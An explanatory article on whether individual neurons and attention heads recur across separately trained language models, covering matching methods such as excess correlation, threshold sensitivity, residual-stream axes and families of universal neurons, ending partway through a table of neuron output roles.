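# Universal neurons and recurring attention-head types across language models

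## The parts of a language model and what it means for a part to recur

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers start with random weights, the numbers that define the network's computation, and adjust them on a very large body of text until the predictions are good. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually produce models that predict about equally well, but it is less clear whether those models work alike inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside these networks, study whether the individual parts of one model have counterparts in the other.

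### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers, and the parts compared here are their neurons and attention heads. Much of the vocabulary for describing these parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI design that many of the comparison studies use, this vector has 768 entries. The vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 pairs, with 12 heads in each attention layer and 3,072 neurons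 in each MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It has an input weight vector, an output weight vector and a bias. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream at some position, the activation of neuron $j$ is

$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b^j)$$

and the neuron adds $a_j\,w_{\text{out}}^j$ to the residual stream. The layer's whole output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. In GPT-2 the function $\sigma$ is the GeLU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It stays near zero when $z$ is well below zero and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The input vector therefore settles which contexts activate the neuron, and the output vector settles what the activation does to the rest of the network.

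An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. For a current position $d$ and each position $s$ up to it, the head computes a weight $A_{ds}$; the weights over all $s$ sum to one. It then adds a weighted mixture to the residual stream at $d$:

$$A_{ds} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_d^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_d = \sum_s A_{ds}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

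Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The four matrices matter only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which positions a head attends to, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends to them. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation has odd consequences in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", which helps it predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The same head must also make "keep in bay" more likely, because what it writes about "keep" does not depend on the word it attends from.

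After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 logits, and a softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token.

### Why counterparts are hard to find

There is no reason to expect neuron 5 in the third layer of one model to resemble neuron 5 in the third layer of another, because the number only marks where the neuron's weights sit in a matrix. Swapping neuron 5 with neuron 9, along with their input vectors, biases and output vectors, doesn't change what the network computes, because the layer still adds up the same terms in a different order. The same is true of attention heads, whose outputs are also added together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) notes that permuting heads "only reorders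 the summands". Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways per layer, and the number of possible orders for 3,072 neurons has more than 9,000 digits.

Training is equally likely to produce any of these orders. Every neuron in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution, so swapping the starting weights of neurons 5 and 9 gives an equally likely start, and the same training would then produce the same model with those two neurons swapped. Anyone comparing two models must therefore search for matching neurons. Layers, however, run in a fixed sequence, so it makes sense to ask whether a part is in the third layer of both models.

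Other changes besides reordering also leave a transformer's behaviour the same. Inside a head, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key matrix. This leaves the QK circuit unchanged, so researchers can meaningfully compare QK circuits between models, but comparing raw query matrices is close to meaningless. One can also rotate the whole residual stream, provided every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates too. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its coordinate axes are no more meaningful than randomly rotated ones. Even after choosing a common rotation for the residual stream, a researcher has to compare QK and OV circuits in those shared coordinates, rather than raw matrices.

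Neurons, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so a rotated mixture of neurons would in general compute something else. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that with GeLU the only exact symmetry is reordering the neurons. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same neuron in two models, but not for the same residual-stream coordinate. Many later models use gated MLP layers, where a neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. In these layers one can also rescale a neuron's activation, or flip its sign, and cancel the change in its output weights. Similarly, one can split an attention head into two with the same QK circuit, each carrying a share of the OV circuit, without changing the total output, so two heads in one model may do the job of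 a single head in another.

These freedoms hide much of the similarity between models. Averaging the weights of two separately trained models normally produces one that performs badly. Theus and colleagues first transformed GPT-2 models into matching coordinates and then found straight paths between their weights along which the loss, the measure of prediction error, hardly rose. Li and Shen found almost no such rise, called a barrier, for language models of 160 million parameters and a small one for models with billions. Separately trained transformers are evidently much more similar than a comparison of their raw weights would suggest. But the barrier measures the loss of the whole network, so a low one doesn't show how many of the aligned neurons would count as the same neuron if examined individually.

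### The universality hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea that parts might recur across models comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that tracks some property of the input. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists universality among its core hypotheses.

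In 2020, Olah and colleagues called the evidence for the hypothesis anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four vision networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They suspected that the hypothesis was true but could not tell whether such cases were typical. They also saw that correlation alone would not settle the question, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often be active on the same pictures even though they are different features. They preferred to characterise several features properly, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

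A second difficulty is that only some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one coherent feature. Others are polysemantic, such as a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues traced one source of polysemanticity in the same network, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition. It lets a network store more features than it has neurons, with little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Two networks could therefore represent cars equally well without having a single car neuron in common.

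So "the same inside" needs a definition. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, separate four senses of universality:

- Functional universality concerns input and output, for instance whether two networks make the same next-token predictions.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps in between. Transformers trained to sort strings might all learn one sorting algorithm, or several.
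- Representational universality concerns the information present, for instance whether every network represents a token's absolute position in the text.
- Implementation universality concerns individual components: whether, say, a neuron that is active on French text turns up in each model.

The recurrence of neurons and heads is implementation universality, and the other three senses of universality can hold without it. This distinction helps reconcile findings from an older literature, mostly on vision models, that Gurnee and colleagues describe as mixed. Some researchers found that differently initialised networks shared little or did not settle on one basis. Others used a linear map to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with almost no loss in performance. Both findings can be right, because the joining experiment tests whether the information is present,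 regardless of which neurons hold it. All four senses come in degrees, from exact equivalence to loose similarity.

The models being compared must also differ in some way, such as in size, architecture, training data, optimiser or random seed. Gurnee and colleagues treat a change of seed as the smallest change available, reasoning that agreement between seeds gives a rough ceiling for the agreement to expect across larger changes. They found that 1–5% of neurons met their standard. Few developers train a large model several times with different seeds, so most of the evidence comes from GPT-2-sized models and from Pythia, a family of small and medium-sized open models with several published seeds.

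### Five ways for two parts to correspond

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, approaches the problem from cognitive science. Neuroscientists compare cell types across brains whose wiring is never identical by looking at what the cells do, when they are active, and what they connect to. Trott proposes five such dimensions for comparing the parts of language models.

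| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Each of several models has a head that attends to the previous token. |
| Position | Heads with that function sit about halfway up the layers. |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Relation | They supply information that a certain kind of later head depends on. |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy the same region of weight space. |

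Two heads must do the same thing to count as the same head, however well they match otherwise. Trott treats the other four tests as grounds for more confidence. The configurational test is hard to apply in practice because many different sets of weights produce the same function, and it requires aligning the two models first. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again, at least roughly satisfy every test except the configurational one. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training, and by definition they work together with previous-token heads.

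The five can diverge even between seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, comparing seeds of Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model. The ability developed along a similar course in every seed, but the layer with the key heads varied markedly, although the models had seen the same tokens in the same order. Trott found that previous-token heads were more regular in when they appeared than in where. Many heads would therefore fail to count as the "same head" if defined by layer, but would count if defined by function or timing.

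### A recurring type and a recurring part

It is easy to confuse the claim that every model has at least one part of a given type with the claim that a given part of one model has a close match in every other model.

Researchers test the claim about types by writing down a definition, such as "attends mostly to the previous token", and checking whether each model has a head that meets it. The result depends on how loose the definition is, and it gives no information about parts that meet no definition. GPT-2 small could share an induction head with every other language model even if none of its other 143 heads had a counterpart anywhere. There is also a selection effect, since researchers name and study a type partly because it turns up more than once. They test the claim about individual parts by taking each neuron or head, including those that nobody can interpret, finding its best match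 in the other model and measuring how good that match is. Two heads may both count as previous-token heads and still match poorly if one attends to the previous token everywhere and the other does so only within words split into several tokens.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ask whether two teams that use the same architecture and the same data end up with the same attention heads. They complain that much interpretability work studies single heads without showing that those heads are representative. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training itself, makes a similar complaint about circuits, that researchers who identify one in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or even in GPT-2 small trained with another seed.

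How far a finding about one model applies to others depends on whether the same parts recur across models. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers might have a "periodic table" of features to consult for each new network. If it mostly failed, they would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Gurnee and colleagues add that detailed manual study of circuits makes less sense if the details differ in every model, and that automated methods would then be a better use of effort. Trott argues that universality would still matter even if automated tools could examine each new model afresh, because researchers would need some account of which models are alike, and in what respects, to interpret the results.

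It is also risky to assume that a part will recur. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease, where a circuit found in one training run may seem to explain the disease but be absent from the next. If a type of head recurred, the researcher would at least know what to look for in the second run. She would need a close match for a particular head to reuse its description without repeating the analysis.

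## How neurons are matched between training runs, and how few match

Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers have to match them by what they do. They usually give two models the same input and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with four image-recognition networks that had the same design, a variant of AlexNet, but different starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%), but their units matched unevenly. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 with their counterparts, and the worst-matched only about 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably, while other features appear in only some networks.

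They chose correlation because it ignores scale. Fur detectors in two networks can correlate perfectly even if one produces values twice as large as the other. But correlation only captures linear relationships, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

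### From correlation to excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They used five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e in each size, which differed only in their seed. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, leaving out padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each text. For neuron $i$ in model a and neuron $j$ in another model $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation

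$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

where $v^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on a token, $\mu_i$ is its mean over all the tokens and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises.

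Gurnee and colleagues calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, which comes to about 9.7 billion correlations for two GPT-2 medium models. Li and colleagues had compared units only within the same layer. The activations would come to nearly ten trillion numbers per model, far too many to store conveniently, so Gurnee and colleagues kept running totals of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products for each pair, then calculated the correlations from these totals at the end.

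The best match of neuron $i$ in model $m$ is whichever neuron $j$ gives the highest correlation. A high value is not yet evidence of a counterpart. Among 98,304 candidates, some neuron is likely to look fairly similar by coincidence, or because both neurons react to something broad, such as the difference between prose and computer code. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline. They took the activations of all the neurons in a layer of model $m$ and multiplied them by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Each resulting signal is a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and there are as many mixed signals as there were neurons. They then searched for the mixed signal that correlated best with neuron $i$ and subtracted that correlation from the one for the real best match. The average difference over the four other models is the excess correlation:

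$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m} \right)$$

The bar marks correlations with the mixed signals. A neuron counts as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a neuron in model a that is active on French text.

| Invented example | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Mean |
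|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the best-matching neuron | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with the best mixed signal | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.22 = 0.58, so this neuron is universal. Another invented neuron, with a mean best match of 0.70 and a mean baseline of 0.25, would fail with an excess correlation of 0.45, even though 0.70 is a fairly high correlation. Because the formula averages over models, a neuron can pass without a counterpart in every model. For example, best matches of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, with a baseline of 0.2 in every model, give an excess correlation of 0.55.

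### The neurons that pass

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (1.27% of the total) passed the test, although the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M and more than three times as high in GPT-2 small.

| Model | Neurons | Share with excess correlation above 0.5 | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% | 1,253 |
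| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

GPT-2 small therefore has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although it has little more than a third as many neurons in total. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they leave the question open because they had no larger models trained with several seeds. Pythia-160M doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. The two models also differ in their training text and in how they encode a token's position, and only the GPT-2 runs used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Any of these differences might matter, but three models are too few to show which ones do.

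Redundancy may be part of the answer, because the neurons in GPT-2 small have weights that resemble one another more than those in the other two models do. If a model has five near-copies of a neuron and each has a good match elsewhere, the count of universal neurons goes up by five, although the models share only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons looked like duplicates, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text. The universal neurons must therefore outnumber the distinct features they represent.

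Neurons that match well in one model tend to match well in the others. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found its best correlation in each of the four other models, then took the gap between the highest and lowest of these. The average gap was 0.049 over all neurons, which means little by itself because most neurons match poorly in every model and have little room to vary. But universal neurons have much higher correlations, which could vary more, and their average gap was still only 0.105. A neuron with excellent counterparts in three models and none in the fourth, like the last invented one above, must therefore be unusual. This makes it more reasonable to speak of universal neurons as a group, and not just of pairs of models that happen to share some neurons.

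A neuron's best match also tends to be at a similar depth in the other model, even though the search covers every layer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers could save computation in larger models by searching only nearby layers.

### How much depends on the threshold

Gurnee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 to call a neuron universal, but say that there is no principled threshold. In five GPT-2 small runs, 300,000 steps into training, 11.33% of neurons pass at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Changing the threshold by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles or halves the share that pass, though the large majority of neurons fail at all three thresholds.

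The 5.71% is also higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT-2 small at the same threshold, but this is not good evidence of a difference between the models, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 5.71% comes from scoring each pair of models separately, and a neuron can pass against one model but fall short on average over four. It also comes from 5 million tokens rather than 100 million, which matters most for neurons that are seldom active. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 has about 1,000 activations in the larger sample but only about 50 in the smaller one, so its correlations there are much less certain.

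The share of universal neurons also grows during training, as measured at the five saved checkpoints of the GPT-2 small models. Neurons that are universal at one checkpoint mostly remain so at later ones, especially in the early and deep layers, so the matches are not just temporary resemblances at the point where training stops. The middle layers are less stable. Li and colleagues also found weaker matches in the middle of their vision networks than in the first layer, which may be relevant, although they compared finished networks rather than stages of training.

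### What the mixed baseline tests

Mixing the neurons in a layer preserves all their information, because applying the inverse of the random matrix recovers the original activations. If two models contained the same information but spread it over their neurons in arbitrary ways, the real neurons of model b would match neuron $i$ no better than the mixed signals do, and that neuron's excess correlation would be close to zero. A high excess correlation means that individual neurons in the two models correspond.

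Suppose that model b has an exact copy of neuron $i$, in a layer of 4,096 neurons that are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. Neuron $i$'s correlation with the copy is 1. In the baseline's random mixtures, the copy is only one of 4,096 contributions of similar size, so neuron $i$'s typical correlation with a mixture is about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The highest correlation among 4,096 such mixtures would be only about 0.06. Baselines in real models should be higher because neurons in the same layer correlate with each other.

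Neurons may not match between two models even if both have a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of superposition in small networks, explains that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but that they often don't. Even when they do, the neurons in the two models might represent different features.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) used networks with random weights as a baseline for matching between trained vision networks. The random networks matched each other better than the trained ones did at all but the narrowest widths, which the paper takes as evidence against the idea that training makes networks converge on the same neurons. But its second experiment found that a network depends heavily on its own neuron basis, even if other networks don't share it. After a random rotation of the representation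 inside a trained network, retraining could not restore the accuracy, and the damage was about as bad as if the layers before the rotation had never been trained.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts a "convergent basis hypothesis", on which networks with different starting weights end up with similar neurons, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", on which they share only the overall geometry. Its results support the convergent hypothesis. Image networks with different seeds aligned better along their own axes than along rotated ones, and the alignment fell gradually as the rotation increased. The same was true of networks with different designs and networks trained on different images. Despite the apparent conflict, these results are compatible with the other paper's, because two trained networks may match less closely than two untrained ones and still match better along their own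 axes than along random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also used random axes for comparison, so a high excess correlation shows that the neuron basis matters in trained models, but not that training has made the neurons more alike than they were at the start.

### Native axes against rotated ones

Excess correlation includes a baseline for each neuron, but the headline figure counts only the neurons above a threshold. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether models' axes correspond on average, and whether the correspondence extends across model families. They compared 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers, and the other three are Mamba models, which replace attention with a different mechanism.

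They studied the coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The residual stream is usually assumed to have no privileged basis. If that held for trained models, one model's coordinates should match another's no better than randomly rotated coordinates would.

For each of 627 English sentences, de Varda and colleagues averaged a model's residual-stream activations over the tokens, leaving out the first token and some final ones whose activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and had inflated the results. They used 60% of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Then they measured how well the matched pairs correlated on sentences not used for matching. Testing on separate sentences matters because, with so few sentences, some of the hundreds of candidate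 coordinates will correlate well by chance. Finally, they rotated the axes of one model by increasing amounts and repeated the matching each time. A rotation preserves every distance between sentences in the representation, so any loss of alignment must come from the change of axes.

De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed. The average correlation was 0.27 along the native axes and 0.25 along fully rotated ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native correlation was higher in all 12 comparisons. It was highest between the two Pythia-160M models, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs. Models of the same design thus resemble each other more overall, but the native axes contribute no more to their resemblance than to that of models from different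 families.

The effect is very consistent but small. Most of the 0.27 survives a random rotation, so it reflects a common geometry that doesn't depend on particular coordinates. To see how much alignment was possible, de Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation that best matched one model's axes to the other's, again testing it on held-out sentences. The best rotation did much better than the native axes in every comparison. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", because they carry some meaning that random axes don't but are far from the axes that would make two models agree best.

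The same ordering appeared when De Varda and colleagues compared the models' axes with brain scans of people reading the sentences, and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness or the emotional tone of words. They also fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks at once, to check whether tailoring the best rotation to each feature separately gave it an unfair advantage. The single rotation did practically as well as 16 separate ones.

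They also followed the effect through training, using pairs of Pythia models in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At the start, the difference between native and rotated alignment averaged 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, it had reached 0.014 and was still growing. The largest increase came after about 30,000 steps. Most of the effect evidently comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

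In every model size except the smallest, native alignment peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, dropped, and then partly recovered. The alignment of rotated axes rose and fell with it, while the gap between the two slowly widened. In the two largest sizes, a measure that ignores the axes and compares only which sentences the models represent as similar rose throughout training. A researcher who looked only at the raw matching scores could have concluded that the larger models were growing less alike.

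Training seems to favour some coordinates of the residual stream, although the architecture treats them all the same. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Adam, the optimiser commonly used to train language models, which scales each weight's update separately and so does not treat all rotations alike. Another possibility is that some coordinates receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and behave like them, in which case the coordinates would recur across models if those neurons did. Both explanations are conjectures. The finding does qualify the view that residual-stream coordinates are meaningless, because it shows that training slightly favours the coordinate axes over other directions.

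The small gap of 0.021 comes from residual-stream coordinates averaged over a sentence, so it should not be read as a measure of how well MLP neurons correspond. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so their axes should matter more than residual-stream coordinates. Averaging over a sentence also blurs the response of any unit that reacts to single tokens, such as a comma or a particular word, and many of the neurons that match best between GPT-2 runs are of this kind. De Varda and colleagues showed some correspondence between axes even where the architecture gives no reason to expect it.

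### What correlation misses

Even with a good baseline, a single correlation can hide a good deal. The problems are easiest to see with simplified neurons that are either on or off, and mostly off. If neuron $i$ is on for $n_i$ tokens, neuron $j$ for $n_j$ tokens, and both for $n_{ij}$ of them, their correlation is approximately

$$\rho \approx \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

Suppose that neuron $i$ is active on all French text, and that its best match in the other model is active on only half of it, say French news. Their correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 leaves 0.51, so the pair would pass the 0.5 threshold even though the first neuron detects French in general and the second only French news. Such partial matches can make models look more alike than they are.

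The opposite error occurs when one model divides a feature among several neurons. If four neurons in the other model each cover a quarter of the French text, each correlates with neuron $i$ at only 0.5. Any positive baseline then puts the excess correlation below the threshold, so neuron $i$ counts as having no counterpart, although the sum of the four neurons would reproduce it exactly. With three neurons the correlation is 0.58, so a baseline of 0.1 would still put the excess below the threshold.

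Li and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried two ways of pairing units between vision networks. One takes the best match for each unit and allows several units to share a partner, as Gurnee and colleagues later did. The other pairs all the units one to one to maximize the total correlation. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse. They suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing gives the sixth filter an almost unrelated partner. Allowing shared partners avoids this, but neuron $i$ may then have its best match in a neuron $j$ that itself has a closer match elsewhere. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares models of different families and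 sizes using the stricter notion of a Rosetta neuron, which requires each neuron in a pair to be the other's closest match.

Researchers can also compare groups of neurons instead of single ones. Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a small number of units in the other network, and found that the networks shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that spanned them. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) calls their treatment of such groups heuristic and proposes a formal theory. The next layer applies a linear map and adds a constant to whatever it receives, so the theory treats two groups of neurons as learning essentially the same thing if their activations differ only by such an operation. This standard is looser than one-to-one matching, but as Gurnee and colleagues note, the researchers who applied it still reported very low similarity between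 networks with different starting weights. So the low number of matching neurons is probably not just the result of comparing them one at a time.

Matched neurons may also respond alike only to common inputs. Two neurons could each be on for 1,000 tokens, 900 of which are the same French words, while the other 100 are chemical formulas for one neuron and baseball scores for the other. Their correlation would be 0.9. They would count as an excellent match, and would probably look like one to anyone who checked the tokens that most often activate them, but they are polysemantic in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues raised this possibility when they tried to explain near-duplicate neurons within a single model. Very few of these had nearly identical weights, which could be because they shared a common feature and differed on rarer ones, or because the model averaged out the errors of several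 slightly different detectors for the same feature. The same doubt applies to matches between models. A larger sample of ordinary text would not remove it, because the rare features would still contribute little to the correlation.

Finally, the measure covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the rest of the model. Two neurons that activate on French text could have a correlation of 1 even if one raises the logits of French words and the other mainly affects a later attention head.

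## What the recurring neurons do

Universal neurons differ from other neurons in ways that can be measured within a single model. Gurnee and colleagues calculated summary statistics for every neuron in one GPT-2 small, one GPT-2 medium and one Pythia-160M model, and ranked each neuron against the others in its layer. Universal neurons typically had a large negative input bias, so the pre-activation $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b$, the input to the GeLU, is usually well below zero and the neuron is inactive on most tokens. Occasionally the pre-activation is very high.

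Two statistics capture this pattern. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from rare, extreme values. A normal distribution has skew 0 and kurtosis 3, and the pre-activations of non-universal neurons are usually close to both. For an idealised neuron that takes a high value on a fraction $p$ of tokens and a single low value on all the others,

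$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the skew is about 32 and the kurtosis about 998. Real universal neurons don't match this idealized case exactly, but their skew and kurtosis are also higher than a normal distribution's.

A neuron that detects one uncommon feature should behave like this, because the feature is usually absent. A neuron that adds up many small, unrelated influences should instead have a roughly normal distribution of pre-activations, as sums of many independent numbers do. Gurnee and colleagues had expected universal neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. The statistics are consistent with this but don't prove it, since a neuron that responds to both chemical formulas and baseball scores would also be rarely active and highly skewed. The matching method may also be biased toward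 such neurons. When a few strong activations supply most of a neuron's variance, another neuron only has to match it on those few tokens to correlate well with it.

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Training included weight decay, a penalty proportional to $\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$, so large weights should survive only if they improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. By contrast, few of the neurons that are active on most tokens have good matches in other models. Their input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so they subtract part of whatever they read from the residual stream. Most are in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain this pattern.

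### What activates them

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or is written in capitals. Some labels came from the vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech and grammatical roles. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the label is known:

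$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens labeled "yes". Suppose that commas make up 1% of tokens, and that a neuron's activation averages 3 on commas (standard deviation 1) and 0 elsewhere (standard deviation 0.1). The variance within the two groups is $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0199$ and the total variance is 0.109, so the score is 0.82. The score is also the square of the correlation between the activation and the label, and that correlation is 0.90 here.

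A neuron may score low only because none of the tests matches what it responds to. For example, if one in ten tokens containing a digit is a year, a neuron that is active on all years and nothing else scores only about 0.1 on the digit test.

The most common family consists of unigram neurons, which are active on one particular word or part of a word. They are mostly in the first two layers, where they add to the information in the embedding, which already gives each token its own vector. A common word can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some unigram neurons respond to all four. Others distinguish between uses of a single token. The token "an" can be a word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism", and neurons that look like duplicates can respond differently to the three. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as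 an extended embedding with more capacity than the original.

Alphabet neurons, a subclass of these, respond most strongly to a single letter standing alone, such as "b", and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. In GPT-2 medium, 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal alphabet neuron, and some have several.

Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron that was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. They then reran the unigram tests with the labels shifted by one position and found many more, most often in layers 4 to 6 (counting from zero). An MLP layer works on each position separately, so an attention head must already have copied the information from the previous position.

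Position neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. Gurnee and colleagues found them by calculating the mutual information between activation and position, a method other researchers had used on OPT, a family of models from Meta. The neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2. They are puzzling because GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, which could supply the same information directly.

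The last two families are broader. Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and they occur throughout the network. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts. Three examples are most active on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and another is active only in medical abstracts. Many respond to any text that isn't in English. Topics are harder to label automatically than commas, so Gurnee and colleagues relied on the Pile's record of where each text came from and on topics they had labelled by hand. They expect this missed many interpretable neurons, so the six families are only a partial classification.

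### What they do to the next token

Neurons can also be grouped by their output weights. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output vector gives one number per vocabulary token:

$$u = W_U\, w_{\text{out}}$$

With activation $a$, the neuron changes the logit of token $t$ by about $a\,u_t$, ignoring the scaling from the final normalisation. For example, if $u_t$ is −0.5 for an opening parenthesis and the activation is 4, that logit falls by 2 and the odds of a parenthesis are multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The calculation also ignores effects through later layers, so it is most accurate for neurons near the end of the network.

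Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns in the entries of $u$.

| Role | Pattern in $u$ | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | A few large positive values, the rest near zero (high kurtosis, positive skew) | Raises the logits of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression neuron | A few large negative values, the rest near zero (high kurtosis, negative skew) | Lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis |
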